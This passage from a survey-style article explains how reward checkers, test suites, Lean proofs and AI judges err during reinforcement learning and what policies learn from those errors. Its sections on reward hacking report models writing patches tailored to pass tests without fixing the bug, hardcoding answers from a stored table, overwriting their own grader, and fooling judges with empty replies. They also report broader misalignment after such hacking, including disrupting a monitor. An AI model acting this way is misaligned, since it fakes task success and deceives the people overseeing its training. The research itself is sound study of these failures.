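Math-Verify appears twice because Xin ran the library with two settings, which gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the answers. The three-stage checker failed to accept rewrites only when it crashed or could not read the input. But it also accepted some wrong answers (false positives). It allows a numerical difference of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller.

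Models do not put stray punctuation in every answer, so these percentages are not error rates for real responses. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) measured error rates on a reasoning model's output, and Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that paper's averages in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. At least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers. Model-based graders more often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers.

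The survey also cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. The checker's false negative rate, the share of correct responses it rejects, can be much lower than that. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are correct, and a checker rejects 8 of them along with all 20 incorrect ones. Its false negative rate is 10%, but 29% of its rejections are mistaken. That second percentage rises as the policy improves and produces more correct responses.

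Reference answers can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

Some checkers need no reference answer because they test whether a response has the required property. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used such checkers, written by a Gemini model, to test proposed counterexamples in algebra and number theory. One of the researchers independently judged 177 responses and traced no error to a faulty checker. The checkers had accepted 101 of those responses. With no mistaken acceptances in a sample of that size, the true share of acceptances that are mistaken could still be up to about 3%.

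### Running tests on code

A program grades code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Two programs written in different ways can both pass, so differences of notation matter less. But the tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates fell by up to 28.9% when researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold.

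SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark built from real bug reports, in which a model must write a patch that makes a project's tests pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took 49 of its tasks and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Patches passed on 14 tasks. Rajan compared them with the project's own fix by reading the changed lines and running both versions on further inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch was the real fix, which leaves 11 tasks (22.4% of the 49) whose tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the project's fix. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier figure from the same study, 28.5%, which is close to what Rajan gets without this comparison.

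A patch that behaves differently from the official fix is not always faulty. Only 4 of the 11 tasks showed the difference on an input that the bug report describes. Some patches were clearly written for the tests, including one that set security options only for the exact file names the test used.

Rajan also examined patches from agents that nobody had asked to cheat. The patches came from a public training set of 5,016 records of agents repairing code, each kept because the final patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, and 19.4% of them gave different results from it on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewed these and classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes and most of the other differences as harmless, but no person checked its judgements. One of the wrong fixes identified the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored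 table.

Tests also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this problem in at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. Adding more tests can make it worse. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the cheating patches, 61.9% of those tests failed on the real fix.

A stronger model can find more of the gaps in a grader's rules, even when the rules stay the same. He and colleagues argue that graders of this kind hold up as models improve, because a compiler or proof checker works the same way whatever model wrote the response. But with the same tests and prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote passing patches that behaved differently from the real fix on 57.8% of the tasks, against 22.4% for Sonnet 4. A false positive rate measured on one model's responses is therefore not an upper limit for the next model's.

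### Proof assistants

A proof assistant checks proofs instead of relying on sampled inputs. In Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Unless the kernel has a bug, an accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not be what its author meant.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A policy asked to prove it would get no reward however good its mathematics was, so the feedback would be uninformative.

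Other mistakes make a theorem too easy to prove. If its assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, and a trivial proof earns the full reward. Lean's arithmetic can also change a statement's meaning without warning. Natural-number subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives zero.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, checked about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks for faults. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a computer could certify the fault, for example by finding numbers that disprove the theorem. The versions share many problems and some warnings are false alarms, so the 4,833 figure is not an error rate. In one case the original problem had two variables swapped, so even a perfect translation into Lean would have been false.

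Translation errors also limit systems that use Lean to grade ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi describe one that has a model restate each answer as a formal theorem and then tries to prove it. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepts are right. Most likely, Lean accepted the wrong ones because it proved a statement that did not match the question.

A person can check a short statement by reading it, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition left out a group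 that belongs on the list, the statement would be false and have no proof. But if a definition let in groups that don't belong, the statement could be weaker but still true, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

The kernel is also software, so it can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Users protect themselves by running several independently written checkers on the same proof, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also built a checker that comes with a formal proof of its correctness.

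Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but a proof can depend on a bug without anyone intending it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on a bug that let Lean report success without the usual kernel check. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

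### The Riemann hypothesis, imagined and proved

Schaul illustrated the closed system with an imagined search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The system contains a policy, the proof checker Lean and a fixed collection of theorems and conjectures. The policy earns +1 for each new proof of a statement in the collection that Lean verifies. It can also invent intermediate results and store them for later use. Over time it proves more of the collection, until it proves the Riemann hypothesis and the observer stops the system.

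In this design the policy cannot raise its reward by inventing easy statements, because proofs of its own lemmas earn nothing. Lean rejects false proofs, so they earn no reward either. Schaul acknowledges that mathematics therefore avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. The reward may still not be informative enough. The policy earns nothing for the Riemann hypothesis until it has a complete proof, so it has to learn from easier statements, and there is no guarantee that proving these will help it prove the hypothesis.

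Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the actual proof with the company's model Claude, and it was released on November 20, 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that describes months of repeated work under expert guidance. Alpöge chose the initial line of attack, and Claude found many of the later steps. Schaul's system trains the policy on Lean's verdicts without human involvement, whereas here an expert guided a model that had already learned from human mathematics, and Lean certified the result. The proof confirms that a checker can handle an argument on this scale, but no one has tested whether a closed system could have found it from +1 rewards.

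People had also agreed on the formal statement in advance. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined its wording. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several checkers had accepted the proof. In a separate check, Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

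Checking took far less work than finding the proof, but it still required large computers. The code is 17 million lines long. When Anthropic earlier asked Buzzard to check a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, so the company had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The observer in Schaul's example only wants to know whether a proof exists. Mathematicians also want to understand why the theorem is true, and Lean does not measure that. Alpöge released no readable paper. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, a 265-page draft dated November 22, still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove.

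### How much of OpenAI's mathematics came with a check

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. Torres notes that most of the results came from a single prompt. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, about 45% of the papers included Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 without any. OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

A paper's Lean code does not always cover its main result. Of 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result. When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had yet run the full set of checks on many of the other theorems, though Buzzard had no reason to expect them to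 fail.

A formal proof can also differ from the written one it accompanies. Torres describes a paper on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In it, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument. The Lean proof still establishes its theorem, but a reward based on it would not measure whether a policy's written explanation was sound.

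### Existing text as the answer key

Text that people have already written can supply rewards in fields without tests or proofs. A program hides the next part of a passage, has the model predict it and compares the prediction with the original. He et al. describe several versions of this method. RPT rewards the model for predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Another version uses longer segments. In a third, RLP, the model writes out reasoning before predicting, and the reward depends on how much that reasoning raises the probability of the true next token. An increase from 0.2 to 0.4 is an information gain of log₂(0.4/0.2), or 1 bit.

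Schaul calls next-word prediction "grounded", since the answer comes from a text that the model cannot alter. But the reward measures agreement with one writer's choice of words. A model that predicts "midday" where the original has "noon" may get no reward, while one that correctly predicts a common mistake in the original gets the full reward.

With a reconstruction reward, as in DuPO, the model performs a task on a text and then tries to recover the original from its own output. If it succeeds, the output has kept the necessary information. Recovery is good evidence of a sound translation, but an output that left every sentence in the original language would also allow perfect recovery, so the reward needs another check to exclude it.

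He and colleagues see the supply of text as the main advantage of these methods, since the number of possible rewards grows with the amount of text and does not depend on what the model already knows. More text provides more feedback but does not bring it closer to the intended goal. It is also hard to measure how often these rewards are wrong. The text contains only one continuation of each passage, so people would have to judge the others, which is the labelling that these methods are meant to avoid.

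## How grading errors change what a model learns

Training can still work when a verifier makes mistakes, provided that it accepts right responses more often than wrong ones. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the probability that it accepts a right response, and the false positive rate (FPR) the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If an accepted response earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, right responses earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR. The gap between them is

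J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that ignores correctness has J = 0, whether it tosses a coin or accepts everything.

### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to predict the course of GRPO training. They assume that errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is right. Let *p* be the share of the policy's responses to a question that are wrong. The verifier accepts a share q = TPR − Jp of all responses, and the rewards have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage of a right response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. The share of wrong responses then changes at the rate

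dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is proportional to the learning rate. The factor p²(1 − p)² makes change slow when nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong responses become rarer and accuracy rises towards 100%.
- If J is zero, the rewards push the policy in no particular direction.
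- If J is below zero, wrong responses take over and accuracy falls towards zero.

Take a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, so that J = 0.6. If half of 100 responses are right, it accepts 45 right ones and 15 wrong ones. The equation gives these speeds of learning:

| Share of responses that are right | Advantage gap, J = 0.6 | Advantage gap, perfect verifier | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
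| 10% | 1.25 | 3.33 | 38% |
| 50% | 1.22 | 2.00 | 61% |
| 90% | 1.64 | 3.33 | 49% |

Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. The table shows that the number of steps can increase by more than a factor of 1/J on questions that the policy usually gets wrong.

They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and flipping the verdicts of the test suite at random. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

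| J | FPR | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction clearly changes at J = 0. The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because false positives did more harm than false negatives. The equation explains this for early training, when most responses are wrong. A high false positive rate then makes the rewards vary more, and dividing by a larger standard deviation weakens the signal.

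Rad and colleagues also argue that, whenever J is positive, noise affects only the speed of learning and not the final result. Their runs were too short to test this, and the claim fails when training includes a KL penalty. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward. Because errors weaken the reward's effect, the policy settles at a lower accuracy than it would with a perfect verifier.

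### Why some models tolerate heavy noise

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for some questions, so that every right response to those questions earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped, J averages 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, J averages zero, and training failed.

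Flipping the grades of every response to a question may be one of the milder kinds of noise. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which doing this to up to 15% of questions kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping the grades of only 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because flipping a whole group of correct responses leaves their rewards equal, while flipping just one makes it score lower than others that are equally correct.

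The result also depended on the model. When Lv and colleagues flipped the grades on 30% of questions for Llama-3.1-8B, its MATH-500 accuracy dropped to zero. J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. They attribute the failure to Llama's weaker reasoning ability before training.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that Qwen already had most of the ability it appeared to gain. They rewarded the model for using phrases such as "we know that" and "let me check", at 0.025 per phrase, regardless of its answers. The phrases brought out a way of working that the model already had, and accuracy rose to a peak of 70.21%. With further training, accuracy declined because the model kept re-examining its work until it ran out of space to give an answer.

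Even random rewards can appear to work. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the test problems may have been in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well the model already fits the task, and argues that this matters more than whether the model was trained on the test problems. Either way, a high score after noisy training on a familiar task is weak evidence that the same noise would be harmless on an unfamiliar one.

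Unlike random flips, wrong reference answers reward the same mistake every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the references were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems.

Some claims that models tolerate wrong labels rest on data with fewer errors than claimed. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that a training set described as 100% wrong contained a significant share of correct answers. With a stricter procedure for collecting wrong answers, wrong labels lowered test accuracy by more than 9%, and current correction methods did not prevent the loss. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the same research, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to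 9.8 points with 100%.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

An error is systematic if it depends on a property of the question or response, such as a format the grader rejects. Some systematic errors give the policy nothing to exploit. For example, if the reference answer is missing for one topic, the policy can't earn a reward on that topic by changing its style. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

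Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. In one run the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and in another any response containing "Certainly". Other runs used random errors, rejected right answers in a common format, or accepted answers within 10% of the right one. After 500 training steps, the two models had these accuracies:

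| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
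| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two words had different effects because the policy worked out its answers differently in each run. In the "Certainly" run, the policy opened with that word and then usually did the sum correctly. Once every response opened with "Certainly", every response scored 1 and learning stopped. In the "python" run, the policy wrote a short program and then made up its output. For a sum whose answer is 79.637, one response gave about −33.05. Because the checker rewarded responses with invented output, training reinforced a method that almost never gave the right answer.

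Egashira and colleagues measure this with a "conditional advantage". They compute each response's advantage as a perfect verifier would have scored it, then average over the responses that contain the trigger. A negative value means that responses with the trigger tend to be worse than the rest. They trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger, and four of them show the pattern:

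| Trigger phrase | Share of initial responses | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase associated with bad answers ruined the model. In the first row, the policy ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. A rarer such phrase did no harm, because the policy stopped using it before the false rewards could build up. Phrases associated with good answers became more common as those answers did, and learning then stalled.

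False negatives were much less damaging, even in an extreme case. One checker rejected every answer written in English, so at the start it rejected nearly all correct answers and J was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo kept answering in English but inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

These triggers are artificial, but policies have also found real ones. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. Phi-4-mini's early attempts to do this failed and it went back to solving problems, but later attempts succeeded. By the end, 99.9% of its responses exploited the grader and it solved 1.2% of the problems. In a similar experiment, however, only two of eight models learned to overwrite the tests through reinforcement learning alone.

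### Training on leaky test suites

Ordinary test suites contain accidental errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured their effect in a preregistered experiment, setting the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated each version with five random seeds.

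After 400 steps, the version trained on the larger test sets did only 0.20 percentage points better on held-out tasks. The upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Both versions had improved on the original model, but the version trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training, with no matching gain in ability.

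To find out what kind of responses had earned the extra reward, Zhang examined all 2,821 that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. About 48% contained real bugs, with a wide interval of 36% to 61% because the bugs cluster in certain tasks. In most of the other cases, the larger set was wrong, either rejecting acceptable code or using inputs that the task did not allow.

That clustering makes the average misleading for some tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 responses per task from the original model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On the 77 training tasks this check marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded responses were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. In about 12% of all groups with a rewarded response, every rewarded response was a false positive, so the entire positive signal went to incorrect responses.

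Training did not make the policy produce these errors more often. The share of rewarded responses that were false positives stayed flat during training and did not grow when training continued to 800 steps. On most of the tasks with persistent errors, the same wrong outputs made up at least as large a share of the untrained model's passing responses as of the trained model's. Experiments with two other model families gave similar results, except that the share of real bugs was 63% in one of them.

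The "python" trigger probably had a different effect from the gaps in the MBPP tests because it applied more widely. Writing "python" earned a reward on every question, so each success reinforced the same habit. A gap in one MBPP task's tests lets a particular wrong program pass, but that program is of no use on the next task. Ordinary gaps are therefore safer than a general loophole, at least for small models in short runs. A stronger model might find a weakness that many test suites share, such as checking only small inputs.

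Zhang also found weak signs of harm in a subset of the averaged tasks. On held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky, the model trained on the original tests scored 1.6 points lower than the other model. But Zhang had not planned this comparison, five tasks account for 60% of the difference, and the result did not clearly replicate in the other model families.

### Why an error rate measured before training does not bound the damage

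A false positive rate is an average over the responses that one policy produces. Training changes how often the policy produces each response, favouring those the verifier accepts.

Suppose that 20 of a policy's 100 responses are right, 8 are wrong but contain a trigger, and 72 are wrong and don't contain it. The verifier accepts all the right responses and the 8 with the trigger. Its FPR is 8/80, or 10%, so J is 0.9. The GRPO formula gives all 28 accepted responses an advantage of +1.60 and the other 72 an advantage of −0.62.

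If training makes all the accepted responses more likely by the same factor, the rejected ones eventually disappear. The verifier accepts all the responses that remain, though about 29% of them are wrong. Its FPR has risen from 10% to 100% and J has fallen from 0.9 to zero, so no signal is left to correct the mistakes. If the errors had been random, each wrong response would still have had a 90% chance of rejection, and accuracy would have kept rising.

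Final accuracy can be far below 71%, because a trigger that works on every question may be easier to learn than the skill. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the checker that accepted approximate answers reached a false positive rate of nearly 100% by about step 50.

A lower initial error rate doesn't guarantee a better result. Egashira and colleagues restricted the checker that accepted approximate answers so that the only inexact answers it accepted were overestimates, or only underestimates. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes, but the policies trained on it did worse, particularly OLMo. They suggest that errors on both sides keep the policy centred on the right answer, while errors on one side push it away.

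The harm a verifier does can also depend on which model is being trained. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word "python" during training, so the trigger that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But it collapsed when trained with the checker that accepted approximate answers, which had only stalled the other two.

Like Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee, a bound on the damage from grading errors requires a limit on how far the policy moves. If training never makes any response more than five times as likely as it was at the start, wrong responses that the grader accepts can grow from 8% of the total to at most 40%, but useful training often exceeds such a limit.

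Static measurements are still useful. Zhang's check of 16 responses per task predicted which tasks would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of those false positives. They recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

### From exploiting a grader to wider misbehaviour

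Another concern is that a model rewarded for cheating on one task will also misbehave on others. This concern came from research that didn't use reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* recounts that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that humans should be enslaved, though none of the training examples concerned those subjects.

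In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. They trained a model in coding environments that the company had used for its real products. After the model learned to exploit these environments, they found strong and consistent misalignment. Their method included synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on artificial documents so that it learns their contents.

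*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the effect in a simple public environment, with four or five training runs for each condition. Learning to exploit the rewards increased misalignment whether the researchers set up the experiment with prompts or with synthetic documents. The documents also raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, mostly on a test of whether the model would disrupt a monitor. Studies that use such documents therefore have to separate their effect from that of the reward hacking.

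Closing the loopholes reduced the misalignment, and so did "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt presents the exploit as acceptable. The researchers also tried to do the same with synthetic documents. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had absorbed the intended belief, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned. Documents could steer what the model learned from rewards when they taught it a new association, but not when they had to override an existing one.

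*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found that reward hacking spread much less to other behaviour. Its model learned to exploit particular environments and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar environments. Beyond seeking easy rewards, its behaviour changed very little. Whether reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on the set-up, and the use of synthetic documents is one difference that could matter.

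Researchers also disagree about what spreads. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), proposes that the model learns a general strategy of treating its evaluator as separate from the task and satisfying it in whatever way is easiest. If so, any exploitable reward could teach the strategy. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the meaning of the exploit matters too, because a prompt that presents it as acceptable leads to less misalignment. Zhang points out that wrong programs that happen to pass weak tests look like honest attempts, and so lack the element of cheating. The leaky-suite experiment did not test whether this makes them safer.

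## AI judges that work from written principles

Developers often use a language model to judge things a coded check can't, such as whether medical advice is clear or a refusal is reasonable. They give the judge the user's question, one or more responses and some written criteria. The judge usually writes out its reasoning, then gives a score or chooses between two responses. Developers can use the score directly as the reward, or collect many choices and fit a reward model to them, as they do with human comparisons.

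### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used such a judge at Anthropic to train a harmless chat assistant without any human labels for harm. They started from a model trained only to be helpful, which would readily explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi. Training then had two stages:

1. The model answered a prompt designed to elicit harmful content, criticised its answer according to a written principle and rewrote it. It did this repeatedly, with a random choice of principle each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.
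2. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a judge model chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to models trained on human labels for harm. Part of that advantage may come from a change in instructions. The earlier labellers had rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the final comparison were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

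People still supplied the harmful requests, all the comparisons for helpfulness, a few worked examples for the prompts, and about ten principles, which Bai and colleagues chose "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way". These principles leave many cases undecided. A principle that favours the less harmful response does not settle how much detail to give someone who asks about a dangerous drug, and two principles can favour different responses. The judge resolves such cases using whatever it learned in earlier training. In doing so, it supplies what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which nobody has written down.

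### A model that grades itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a single model, Llama 2 70B, both write and grade responses. It wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers averaged three scores per response and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other without a separate reward model. The updated model then graded the next round.

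The process began with 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the example gradings, and the researchers kept those that agreed with human rankings. After two rounds of self-grading, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. Its grading also agreed more closely with human rankings. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which suggests that the method mainly helped it make better use of its existing knowledge. Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to level off.

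### Rubrics

In 2025 and 2026 many developers turned to rubrics, which give each question its own list of weighted criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. A program then divides the total weight of the desirable criteria the response meets and the undesirable ones it avoids by the sum of all the weights.

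Suppose a rubric for a question about a baby's fever gives 5 points for advising medical care that day, 3 for listing signs of dehydration and 2 for not recommending aspirin. A response that leaves out only the signs of dehydration scores 7 out of 10 points, or 0.7. Adding them raises the score to 1, even if the response also recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol, because no criterion mentions doses.

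Experts write some rubrics by hand, as physicians did for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations used for testing. Mahmoud and colleagues instead trained with rubrics that a model had generated from reference responses. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy scored 35.9 on HealthBench when its training rubrics were written with references, and 32.0 when they were written without them.

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to separate a judge's mistakes from a rubric's omissions, so they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models checked the verdicts but did not influence training. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63%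 to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Judges marked a multi-part criterion as met when the response satisfied only some of its parts, inferred claims that the response never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

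Using a better judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. After medical training with the strong judge, frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for containing something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. This imbalance probably encouraged longer answers with more false claims, though the experiment did not test this by changing the weights. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, and their reference judges are models.

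The researchers found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of when the frontier models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

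### Rewards for saying nothing

Judges can also accept responses with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, its reference answer and one of ten empty replies, such as a colon or "Solution", and asked only whether the reply matched the reference. The table compares how often judges accepted these replies with their accuracy on VerifyBench, a standard test of answer checking. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any single reply on any of five question sets.

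| Judge | VerifyBench accuracy | Empty replies accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the table shows that judges with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary responses can differ greatly on responses the test does not contain.

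Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the model's outputs correct.

Policies do not exploit every flaw in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a testbed for giving a judge known biases and checking whether a policy learns to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

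### Stronger models make less visible mistakes

A judge may also become less reliable because the responses improve. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that had no reference answer. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right solution from the stronger model, J, its acceptance rate for right responses minus its rate for wrong ones, could be at most 0.17.

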